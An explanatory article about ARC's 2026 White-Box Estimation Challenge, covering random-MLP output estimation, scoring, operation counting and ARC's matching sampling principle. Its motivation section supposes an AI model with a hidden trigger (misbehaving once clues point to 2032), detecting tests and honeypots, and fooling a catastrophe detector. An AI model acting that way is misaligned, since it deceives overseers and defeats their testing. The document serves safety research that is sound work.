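# The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge

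## The task, the organisers and the three rounds

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, or WhestBench, is a research contest that ran in 2026. Each entrant writes an algorithm that receives the random weights of an untrained neural network and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. The algorithm may use only a fixed number of arithmetic operations on each network. Entries score better for smaller errors and for using fewer operations than the limit.

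The Alignment Research Center (ARC) runs the contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. ARC is a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical research on how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against human intentions. It announced the contest on 2 June 2026 in a post by Jacob Hilton, Paul Christiano and Wilson Wu that described the task and promised at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

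The task comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which ARC had released the month before. The paper describes algorithms that estimate a network's average output without running the network on any input. For networks with wide layers, these algorithms beat the usual method of running the network many times and averaging the results. They get worse as the number of layers grows, and ARC hoped that entrants would find something better. ARC eventually aims to answer questions about trained AI systems that testing cannot reliably settle, and random networks are a first step.

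### The network and the quantity to estimate

The contest uses multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. An MLP repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each number in the result. Here the function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces every negative number with zero. Each number in a layer is the activation of one neuron. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers.

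The input X is a list of n independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Write h(ℓ) for the activations of layer ℓ. The input counts as layer zero, so h(0) = X.  Every later layer comes from the one before it by the same rule:

h(ℓ) = ReLU(W(ℓ) h(ℓ−1)),

where ℓ runs from 1 up to the depth L.

Each W(ℓ) is an n-by-n matrix whose entries are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The networks have no biases, which are constants that most practical networks add before the ReLU.

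The variance 2/n keeps the activations at a steady size from layer to layer. Suppose the squares of the activations in one layer add up to n, as the squares of the inputs do on average. The weighted sum entering each neuron of the next layer then has variance (2/n) × n = 2 over the random choice of weights. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which halves the average square from 2 to 1. So the squares in the next layer again add up to about n.

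What an entry has to estimate is the expected output, the average of each final-layer activation over all possible inputs:

Y_i = E[h_i(L)], with X drawn from the standard normal distribution.

The weights stay fixed while the inputs vary. Wu and colleagues stress this because much of the theory of random networks also averages over the weights. Averaging over the weights gives the same result for every neuron in a layer and no information about any particular network. Entrants have to capture how one random network differs from another, so an algorithm has to use the given network's weights or run the network.

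If the algorithm's estimate for neuron i is Ŷ_i, its mean squared error on one network is

MSE = (1/n) Σ_i (Ŷ_i − Y_i)².

Entries also return estimates for all the earlier layers, but these serve as a diagnostic. The organisers explained at a public question session that scoring every layer would have combined many separate problems, one for each depth, into a single number (AIcrowd, *Townhall Summary & Recording*, 2026). The contest makes one small change to the networks in ARC's paper, dropping the extra matrix multiplication at the end, which has no ReLU after it. This makes essentially no difference, because anyone who has the average of h(L) can multiply it by the last matrix to get the average of the product.

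### Sampling and its error

The standard way to estimate such an average is sampling, or the Monte Carlo method, which means running the network on N random inputs and taking the mean of the N outputs. Each run is called a forward pass.

If a neuron's activation has variance σ² over random inputs, the mean of N independent activations has variance σ²/N. The sample mean is unbiased, so this variance is also its expected squared error. The typical error is the square root of that, σ/√N, so each extra digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many forward passes. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* says that roughly 1% accuracy takes 10,000 passes, or about 10 billion operations for a network 256 wide and 8 deep.

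That is slow, but width and depth affect σ²/N only through σ², which stays moderate in these networks. Depth hurts sampling only because each pass takes more compute, in proportion to the number of layers.

The organisers have no formula for the true averages, so they produce the answer key by sampling. According to AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated*, they run each network on one billion inputs. The final-layer variance averages about 0.18, so the squared error in the key is that figure divided by a billion, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small to matter for any entry so far.

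Entrants have far less computation available. In AIcrowd's *Stage 1* tutorial, 1,000 forward passes through a 256-by-8 network take 1.055 billion operations. The first-round budget was 68 billion operations per network, enough for about 64,000 passes, which would give a squared error of about 0.18/64,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁶. By comparison, an entry that answers zero for every neuron has an error of about 0.74 on the tutorial's example network. Plain sampling is therefore already very accurate, and a cleverer algorithm has to be extremely accurate to be worth using.

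### The first layer exactly, and the trouble with the second

For the first layer nobody needs to sample. Take one first-layer neuron and call its list of weights w, with length |w| (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Before the ReLU, the neuron's value is z = w·X, a weighted sum of independent normal variables. Any such sum is itself exactly normal, in this case with mean 0 and variance |w|². The mean after the ReLU is an integral over the positive half of the bell curve:

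E[max(z, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ z · exp(−z²/(2|w|²)) / (|w|√(2π)) dz = |w| / √(2π).

The vector w has n entries of variance 2/n, so |w|² is close to 2. When it equals 2, the mean activation is √2/√(2π) = 1/√π, or about 0.564. At width 256, |w| typically differs from √2 by about 4%, so most of the neurons' means fall between about 0.54 and 0.59. The formula gives each mean exactly in a few hundred operations. Sampling is much less accurate on this layer. The variance of each activation is about 1 − 1/π, or 0.68, so even 64,000 forward passes leave a squared error of about 10⁻⁵.

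This is the appeal of a white-box method, which uses the network's weights. A black-box method, such as plain sampling, uses only the network's outputs for the inputs it is given.

The exact calculation stops working one layer later. A second-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of first-layer activations, and those are no longer normal: each is exactly zero half of the time and follows the positive half of a bell curve otherwise. Some facts about the sum are still available in closed form. The write-up by one entrant, skibidi toilet (2026), *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, uses a known formula for two first-layer neurons whose weight vectors u and v meet at an angle θ. Multiply their two activations together, and the average of that product over all inputs is

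|u||v| · [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / (2π).

When u and v are at a right angle, this formula reduces to |u||v|/2π, the product of the two separate means, as it should for independent neurons. Applying the formula to every pair of neurons gives the exact mean and variance of each second-layer sum.

The mean and variance of a neuron's input are not enough to determine its average after a ReLU, which depends on the whole shape of the input's distribution. Suppose a second-layer neuron has a single input, h = max(x, 0), with x standard normal and a weight of 1. Since h is never negative, the second ReLU changes nothing, and the true mean is 1/√(2π), about 0.399. Treating h as normal with the same mean and variance gives a mean of about 0.485 after the ReLU, more than 20% too high, because the ReLU raises the mean by replacing the normal distribution's negative values with zero.

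With 256 inputs instead of one, the sum is much closer to normal and the error is far smaller, but even small errors matter in a contest where plain sampling reaches 3 × 10⁻⁶. From the third layer on, the mean and variance of the sums are also only approximate, because they depend on second-layer averages that no longer have exact formulas. The activations within a layer also become correlated, and the correlations build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues describe the departure from a normal distribution with cumulants, a sequence of numbers that starts with the mean and the variance. For a normal distribution, all cumulants after those two are zero.

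### Sizes, dates and prizes

The contest had a warm-up round and two prize rounds, each with its own network size and budget of floating-point operations (FLOPs, a computer's basic arithmetic steps).

| Round | Width × depth | Weights per network | FLOP budget per network | Dates in 2026 | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 0.5 million | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 28 May (scheduled) to 17 June | none |
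| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 2.1 million | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 18 June to 10 August | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 16.8 million | 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 × 10¹²) | 18 August (scheduled) to 17 October | $100,000 |

The budgets grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of the networks. If a forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, each of the three budgets allows about 65,000 passes. An entrant who only sampled would therefore have had nearly the same number of samples in every round, while the difficulty of the problem changed for entrants who used other methods.

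Phase 1 used networks of the same width as the warm-up's but four times deeper, which made estimation harder for ARC's own algorithms. The organisers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best Phase 1 methods had mostly been variations on sampling, and that they had chosen wider, shallower networks for Phase 2 to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, below the warm-up's 1/32. The organisers still expected 16 layers to be deep enough to be difficult.

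The contest ran behind schedule. AIcrowd had planned to close Phase 1 on 31 July and Phase 2 on 19 September, announce results on 1 October, and hold a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December. In July, participants found ways to run computations without the contest's software counting all the operations. AIcrowd described the repairs in its *Phase 1 update* (2026) and moved the end of Phase 1 to 10 August. Phase 2 was then due to open on 18 August, but no launch post appeared that day, and one participant started a forum thread, *Phase 2*, to ask whether the round had begun. Submissions closed on 17 October, and written descriptions of methods were due a week later. A participant asking a question under the Phase 2 launch post gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners.

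The original prize pool was $100,000, all for Phase 2. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) added $50,000 for Phase 1. The three best scores in Phase 2 earn $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000. Another $20,000 goes to the best algorithmic contribution, which ARC chooses based on both the score and the ideas in an accompanying write-up. Each Phase 1 prize is half its Phase 2 equivalent. Winners must release their code under an open-source licence. Smaller awards, typically $500 to $5,000, go to people who report bugs or otherwise help the contest.

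The rules allow any method of estimation, despite the contest's name. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* (2026) invited sampling, analysis of the weights, mixtures of the two and algorithms developed with the help of language models. ARC allowed all of these because it ultimately wants whichever algorithm performs best, but it said in the announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely.

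## Why ARC wants estimates that do not depend on sampling

Sampling is good enough for most averages, but often not for one that ARC is interested in, the probability that an AI system does something catastrophic. This probability is the average, over inputs, of a quantity that equals 1 when the system causes a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a system fails on one in a billion random inputs. If it handled a billion such inputs a day, it would fail about once a day. In a test of a million, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.001. Testers would need about three billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

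The million-input test also estimates the failure probability poorly. It nearly always gives zero, and in the rare run that includes a failure it gives one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. If the failure probability is p and the number of trials is N, sampling has an expected squared error of about p/N. Always guessing zero has a squared error of p², so sampling is more accurate only when N is larger than 1/p.

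A failure that is rare in testing can become much more likely if conditions change afterward. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, gives this as the main reason to worry about even a one-in-a-billion risk, which some developers might accept. He imagines a model that looks for clues to the current year in everything it reads. It behaves exactly as its developers want until the clues point to 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed it, but an intelligent system might notice the inconsistencies and work out that it is being tested. When ARC announced the contest, it similarly warned that a highly intelligent system may not fall for "honey pots", which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Searching for the trigger can also be close to hopeless. For example, a model could wait for an input whose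 cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, is a long string of zeros.

If testers could estimate tiny probabilities well, they would need only a distribution of inputs that occasionally includes a convincing fake of 2032, instead of having to produce one. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers are unsure of, such as the name of the president, so that some combination is likely to look right. Suppose an algorithm can determine from the weights that three neurons each check one detail and that the model misbehaves when all three are active. It can then estimate how often the model would misbehave, even if no example has been found.

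### Training against a catastrophe detector

Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, describe a training scheme that would use such an estimate. A model M turns an input x into an output. A second system, the catastrophe detector C, examines the output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The detector could be a group of AI models that investigate each output at length, which may make it too slow to run on everything M produces once M is in use. The developers therefore rely on it during training, which has two opposing parts. One part adjusts the distribution of inputs, D, to make catastrophes more likely. The other adjusts M to make them less likely. Both parts work on the same number:

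E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

This is the probability of a catastrophe, which the developers have to estimate. If they estimate it by sampling and no sampled input leads to a catastrophe, they get zero, which neither part of the training can use. An estimate deduced from the weights might be 10⁻⁹, which training could then lower. ARC's algorithms for random networks already do well on simple rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes. Their relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, which are a hundred times too small to measure with that many samples.

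Neyman and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how much an algorithm could gain from using a model's structure. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three separate conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results would take about 3 million. A person could follow this explanation, but ARC expects explanations in general to be as large and unreadable as the network itself, so it wants an algorithm to use them.

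Better estimates alone would not make the scheme safe. A model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, and training would then reward the deception. ARC hopes to deal with this through mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that pass the detector for an unusual reason. That idea is at a much earlier stage, and according to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. A listener at Hilton's talk also objected that real failures would probably develop over long interactions, and that a single input might not trigger them. Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover whole interactions, including any programs the model runs along the way, and that this sounded "scarily ambitious".

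### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Informally, the conjecture is that if random sampling can estimate an average, a mechanistic algorithm can estimate it at least as well with the same amount of computation, although the algorithm may need to be given information about the relevant structure.

A mechanistic algorithm deduces its estimate from the structure of the computation. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a rough analysis gives no reason for its average output to differ from zero. The network is then run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1 by assuming that the other inputs give similar results. Neyman and colleagues want a mechanistic estimator to answer 100/2ⁿ. It counts the hundred inputs it has checked and keeps its estimate of zero for the rest, because it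 has found no reason why the results should carry over. If the network really does output 1 everywhere, they expect there to be a short explanation, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation. This is very cautious, but assuming that untested inputs are similar would miss the model that starts misbehaving in 2032, since that model behaves well on every input its testers try.

The same caution applies to sampling inside the network. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of an algorithm that calculates the distribution of activations at layer 4, draws a hundred samples from it, and finds that two neurons in later layers are correlated. The algorithm still may not assume that the correlation holds in general. By this standard, a contest entry that analysed the early layers and estimated the rest by sampling would not be mechanistic. An estimator may use randomness to choose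 which cases to examine, as long as it does not assume that the other cases resemble them.

ARC's full statement uses these symbols:

- M is an architecture, such as an MLP of a given size, and θ is one setting of its parameters. Together they define a computation, M_θ.
- x is a random input and c is a random "context", both strings of bits. M_θ(c, x) is a real number.
- π is the explanation, a string of bits that describes the structure of M_θ.
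- ε is the error tolerance. The sampler that serves as the standard of comparison uses 1/ε² random inputs.
- G_M is the estimator, which receives θ, π, c and ε and returns a number.

The principle is that every architecture M has an estimator G_M that works for all parameters θ. For each θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

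1. G_M runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which means at most a constant multiple of the time for 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
2. E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G_M is mechanistic.

The left side of the inequality is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the mean squared error of sampling, σ²/N, which equals ε²σ² with N = 1/ε² samples.

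ARC added the context c so that π could not simply contain the average for the estimator to copy out. The same explanation π has to work for every possible c, and a list of all the answers would usually be far too long.

In the contest's problem, c is the random weights, and θ and π are empty. Random weights have no special structure to describe, so the estimator needs no explanation. For trained networks, ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm tracks the training and builds π along the way, using at most a constant multiple of the compute used for training. Neyman and colleagues think even doubling the training compute would be well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

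### The evidence for the principle

ARC starts from the idea that when a simple analysis is wrong by more than chance would allow, there must be a structural reason. For example, suppose each variable in the formula (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true half of the time. An analysis that treats the two brackets as independent puts the probability that the formula is true at ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because both brackets contain x₂. Given an explanation that identifies the shared variable, the estimator can correct the error without evaluating the formula on any inputs.

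Some computations also have a part with no structure that an estimator can exploit. Suppose an output depends on only 10 of 100 input bits, and otherwise looks random across the 1,024 combinations of those 10. The estimator then has to check the combinations one by one. If it has time for only 512, it can count those and treat the rest as coin flips, which gives an expected squared error of 1/8,192. Sampling with 512 runs gives 1/2,048, which is only four times as large. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in general. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have far more structure.

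Wu and colleagues make the bolder conjecture that a mechanistic method, given a record of how the parameters came about, can match any estimation procedure, including the most sophisticated forms of sampling. They acknowledge that this implies an algorithm could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without playing any games.

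The firmer evidence comes from problems that ARC has solved. Besides its result for wide random MLPs, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, treat several problems in which the quantity to average is a product of k random factors:

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_k, x).

In random 3-SAT, each c_i is a random clause such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇", and F is 1 if the assignment x makes the clause true. The product is 1 only if x satisfies every clause, so its average is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the whole formula. In the random permanent, x is a random way to pick one entry from each row and column of a matrix, and the factors are the chosen entries. The product's average, times the number of possible choices, is the matrix's permanent, which is like a determinant without the minus signs. In a geometric version,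 each of the k factors is 1 if x lies on the right side of a random plane, and the average is the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active.

ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time. It simplifies the result after each step, because an exact description would soon become too large to handle. For the planes, it keeps the best approximation by a polynomial of low degree. The later factors are drawn at random from a known distribution, so the algorithm can predict which information is likely to matter for them and discard the rest. In all but one of the cases that Hilton, Robinson and colleagues worked through, the method roughly matched or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

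These successes cover quite different problems, but they are all random instances, in which π is empty. The principle covers every possible θ, and ARC has much less to show for cases where a non-empty explanation π is needed. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of that type. ARC's *AlgZoo* says that matching sampling on a trained network with just 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

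ARC's own experiments on small trained language models also favoured black-box methods. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often a model would rank a particular word fragment first, when that probability was between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. The best white-box method ran the model on some inputs, split each set of final activations into two parts, and recombined the parts in every possible pairing, so that n runs gave n² artificial examples. It beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for having favoured them, did better still. The white-box method used little of the model's internal structure. It also assumed that the two parts were independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*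 (2026) points out that the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, so its estimates can be biased.

Another weakness is that the principle depends heavily on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a plain-language guide to the principle, notes that sampling already meets the conditions on time and error. All of the difficulty is therefore in the third condition, that the estimator be mechanistic. Refuting the principle would require proving that no mechanistic estimator is good enough for some computation, which is hard without a definition of the term. ARC says its researchers can nearly always agree on whether an algorithm qualifies. That is enough to guide their own work, but outsiders, or an AI system searching for proofs, have no exact criterion to check against.

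### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

For about six months in 2026, ARC tried to get around the missing definition. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues conjectured that, by a standard with no informal terms, some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. Their note of 4 December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported how the attempt ended.

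The standard is cumulative squared error, the sum of an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows from one run to two, three and so on without end. Measured in units of the output's variance, sampling has a squared error of exactly 1/N after N runs, so its total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

This sum is infinite, though it grows slowly, reaching about 14 after a million terms and 21 after a billion. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, with each group twice as long as the last. An estimator that was always a hundred times more accurate than sampling would still have an infinite total, because a hundredth of infinity is infinite. For the total to be finite, the advantage over sampling has to keep growing with the budget, but it can grow slowly. An error of 1/(N (ln N)²) at large N is small enough. ARC describes the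 required gain as a logarithmic speedup.

ARC found mechanistic estimators with a finite total for several quantities. One was the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random k-SAT formula, where each clause has k variables, for any fixed k. Another was the result of multiplying and summing random tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several indices. A third was the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, and that estimator worked even in the worst case.

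Shortly before ARC was to release a paper on the conjecture, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in a direct collaboration between the two organisations. The counterexample is a long chain of random maps between a fixed set of states. Each input belongs to one of a huge number of groups, starts in a random state, and follows its group's map at every layer. The groups merge from layer to layer, and the output depends on which half of the states the input ends in. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and concluded that it was a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording.

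Strictly speaking, it disproves a version of the conjecture that measures computation only by the number of lookups in a table of random values. To extend the result to ordinary computation, ARC may need to assume that certain calculations have no shortcut, as cryptographers routinely do. ARC considers the main conjecture very likely false.

The matching sampling principle still stands because it does not require an estimator to beat sampling. In the counterexample, no estimator can achieve the growing advantage that the stronger conjecture required, but a mechanistic one could still do as well as sampling. ARC therefore calls the result "only a small negative update" on the principle. ARC is more discouraged about building mechanistic estimates by splitting a quantity into independent contributions. It has also lost much of its hope of finding a simple formal substitute for the principle,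 which was the goal of the work. If a finite total had always been achievable, researchers could have told AI systems to search for estimators with that property, without having to explain what "mechanistic" means.

Even before the counterexample, this substitute had a flaw, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods could satisfy it. These methods run the computation on points spread evenly over the space of inputs, whereas ordinary sampling draws each point independently. In one dimension, N evenly spaced points give an error of at most about 1/N for a well-behaved function. The squared error is at most about 1/N², and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, so the total can be finite. But these methods still rely on the assumption that untried points resemble the ones already tried, which ARC wants to rule out. An AI system told to look for a finite total could meet that request by returning a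 quasi-Monte Carlo method.

ARC still sometimes gives AI systems this target, since many of the mechanistic estimators it has found meet it, but the work is no longer a priority. ARC spent about a person-year on it and now regards that as a strategic mistake, mainly because AI systems would probably soon be able to solve such a formal problem.

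## How entries are scored and computation is counted

An entry is a Python program that AIcrowd's scoring software (the grader) runs on one network after another. For each network, the program receives the weight matrices, the FLOP budget and a random seed. It returns a table of estimates, with one row per layer and one column per neuron. The grader compares the last row with the reference averages.

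If the program fails on a network, the grader replaces its whole table with zeros. According to AIcrowd's *Participant Guide*, a program fails if it goes over the budget, crashes, runs out of memory or time, or returns a table with the wrong shape or infinite values. The other networks still count, but a single failure ruins the entry's score. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* puts the squared error of an all-zero table at about 0.83 for the warm-up networks. One such error among 50 networks adds nearly 0.02 to the average, while good Phase 1 entries scored around 10⁻⁷. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of entrants' write-ups, jamesrahenry reported that the entrant pranay212 used 56,000 pairs of input points instead of the full 65,536 to avoid such failures. The full set was more accurate in pranay212's tests but left too little margin on difficult networks.

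### The adjusted score

The grader multiplies the raw error on each network by the share of the budget that the entry used, then averages over all M networks:

adjusted score = (1/M) Σ_m e_m · max(0.1, C_m/B).

Here e_m is the raw error on network m, C_m is the computation counted for that network, and B is the budget. The multiplier never falls below 0.1, so an entry gains nothing by using less than a tenth of the budget. Without this floor, an inaccurate entry could win by using very little computation. After a failure, the multiplier is 1.

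The multiplier floor was 0.1 in all three rounds, although AIcrowd's challenge page gave it as 0.5 in June. The warm-up documentation has 0.1, and AIcrowd's August update on Phase 1 listed "the 0.1 multiplier floor" as unchanged. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, reports that in Phase 2 an example program from the starter kit used 2.35% of the budget and received a multiplier of 0.1. The challenge page had probably kept figures from an earlier draft. It also gave a warm-up budget of 3.4 × 10¹⁰, exactly half the real one. AIcrowd's *flop counting model* once counted a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation instead of two, which would explain the halved budget.

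For example, one of Team Puffi's Phase 1 entries had a raw error of 1.8945 × 10⁻⁷ and an adjusted score of 9.0914 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.480 times the raw error. If the multiplier had a floor of 0.5, the score could not have been lower than 9.47 × 10⁻⁸. The entry's average multiplier was 0.483, so it used about 1.31 × 10¹¹ of the 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations allowed per network.

The two ratios, 0.480 and 0.483, differ because the grader multiplies each network's error by its multiplier before averaging. Team Puffi wrote the score as the average error times the average multiplier, plus the covariance between the two. The covariance was about −6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the entry tended to use slightly less computation on networks where its error was larger. This improved its score by less than 1%.

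### What the budget buys

The Phase 1 budget pays for about 65,000 forward passes, at 2 × 256² × 32 ≈ 4.2 million operations each. The entrant qi_zhang5 measured the variance of the final activations as about 0.0405, which predicts a squared error for plain sampling of

0.0405 / 64,850 ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻⁷.

The observed figure was 6.47 × 10⁻⁷, less than 4% higher. Another entrant, andrei_bulzan, found the same number in the grader's reports, which include a sampling estimate for comparison.

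The same calculation for the other rounds gives these benchmarks:

| Round | Operations per pass | Passes within the budget | Final-layer variance | Squared error of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 1.05 million | 64,850 | 0.18 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Phase 1 | 4.19 million | 64,850 | 0.0405 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Phase 2 | 33.6 million | 65,536 | about 0.08 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

For Phase 2, the error is 504aldo's figure for plain sampling, and the variance is calculated from it. The variance falls with depth because these networks map different inputs to increasingly similar outputs. The Phase 1 networks were four times as deep as those in the warm-up, which made the problem harder for ARC's algorithms but made sampling, their main competitor, more than four times as accurate.

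A plain sampler gets the same score whether it uses a tenth of the budget or all of it. Halving the number of passes doubles the error and halves the multiplier, so the product stays the same. Extra computation improves the score only if it reduces the error more than proportionally. The entrant omer_kiraz, who used evenly spread input points, scored best with about 20,000 of them. Using 40,000 reduced the raw error by 42% but made the adjusted score 15% worse.

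Team Puffi's score of 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about seven times better than the observed sampling benchmark, so sampling would have needed about seven times as much computation to reach the same raw error.

Methods that use little computation and never run the network have their error reduced by the full factor of ten, but they can still score worse than plain sampling. The starter kit includes a program that tracks the means and covariances of the activations from layer to layer. On the warm-up networks, it used 404 million operations, well under 1% of the budget, and had a raw error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Its adjusted score was therefore 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, worse than plain sampling. On the wider Phase 2 networks, the same method scored 3.93 × 10⁻⁷, about three times better than sampling.

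The lower variance in Phase 1 also made the billion-pass reference averages more accurate. Their squared error was about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, less than a thousandth of Team Puffi's raw error. The first layer allows a check because its variance is known to be about 0.68, which gives an expected squared error of 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The entrant trim_qewas estimated the noise in the first-layer targets at 6.77 × 10⁻¹⁰.

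### Counting operations with flopscope

Scoring depends on counting operations fairly, so entrants do their arithmetic with flopscope, a Python library that works like NumPy, the usual library for numerical work. Flopscope uses the sizes of the arrays to count the operations in each calculation. Multiplying two 256-by-256 matrices counts as 2 × 256³, or about 34 million, operations however long the computer takes, so a faster machine gives no advantage. On the grader, a separate process holds the arrays and does the arithmetic, and the entrant's program only sends it instructions.

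The difficult part is deciding how much computation each operation should count as. When Phase 1 began, flopscope counted operations the same way for every number format and did not count copying or looking up values, as AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!* explained. Entrants soon found ways to benefit from both rules. Multiplying a complex number a + bi by a real number c gives both ac and bc, but flopscope counted only one multiplication. Because look-ups were not counted, a program could also fetch results from a large table it had prepared in advance instead of doing arithmetic that would have been counted.

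In late July, AIcrowd changed how it counted operations and regraded the affected entries. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers now counted twice as much as arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers counted as at least six operations. Copying counted as one operation per value, and sorting or looking up values counted as four.

The rules still allowed other ways of reducing the count. Strassen's algorithm splits each matrix into quarters and combines them with seven smaller multiplications instead of the usual eight, but needs some extra additions. Applying it again to the smaller matrices reduces the count further. In September the organisers told 504aldo that Phase 2 entrants could repeat it any number of times. This actually reduces the arithmetic, though it doesn't help anyone understand the network.

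AIcrowd also allowed entrants to pack up to 32 true-or-false values into a single integer and process them together, with each operation counted as if it acted on one value. Counting more for these operations would have penalised legitimate work, because flopscope cannot distinguish a packed integer from an ordinary one. The trick has limited use in this contest because most of the computation is multiplying matrices of decimal numbers.

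### The charge for time outside flopscope

In Phase 1, entrants could also do calculations outside flopscope, using other libraries or their own compiled code. flopscope could not count those operations, so the grader charged for the time they took:

C = F + λR.

F is the number of operations that flopscope counted. R is the residual time, the seconds that a program spent outside flopscope, excluding flopscope's own bookkeeping. λ is 10¹¹ operations per second. At this rate, 2.72 seconds of residual time would use up the whole Phase 1 budget, so even ordinary Python instructions could add substantially to the charge. One of andrei_bulzan's entries took about 46 seconds per network, and just 0.17 seconds of residual time accounted for 12% of its charge.

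The organisers intended the rate, λ, to be unfavourable, so that entrants would have no reason to avoid flopscope. But λ was roughly the speed of one processor core, and the grader gave each program 16 virtual processors, so a program that used them all at once could do the work of many cores while being charged for only one. In *Potential flopscope accounting bypass bug*, Kerensa and jtel (2026) discussed how to detect this from public data. Counted operations made up less than 0.1% of the charge on several entries near the top of the leaderboard, compared with 93% on an entry that one of the two had submitted.

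On 3 August, AIcrowd limited entrants' code to one physical core. According to an entrant who replied to AIcrowd's update, this changed the leading scores by a factor of about six. The entrant also estimated that a single modern core could still do 1.5 to 2 × 10¹¹ operations per second on large matrix multiplications, so the outside route could still reduce the counted computation by up to half. AIcrowd acknowledged that the route still lowered the count for matrix multiplications of certain sizes. This exception mattered because nearly all the work in a forward pass is matrix multiplication.

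Counting time toward the score also made scores depend on the grading machines. In a forum post, *Recommendation*, an entrant reported that identical code scored quite differently at different times, depending on how busy the machines were. The entrant considered raising λ, capping residual time, or scoring only the operations that flopscope counts and forbidding the rest. Raising λ would not have solved the problem, and it would have been unfair to some calculations, because the time per operation can differ by a factor of about 100 between a matrix multiplication and a function such as an exponential.

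### The Phase 2 code rules

Phase 2 combined the last two options. AIcrowd set λ to zero, so C = F, and required entrants to do all computation through flopscope. It reasoned that accuracy for a fixed amount of computation is meaningful only if everyone's computation is counted the same way. Entrants could use Python's standard library to organise their programs' work, but they could not include their own copy of NumPy, run compiled code, or start extra threads or processes. Data files, such as tables and trained weights, were still allowed. Automated checks looked for violations, and a person reviewed the cases the checks could not settle.

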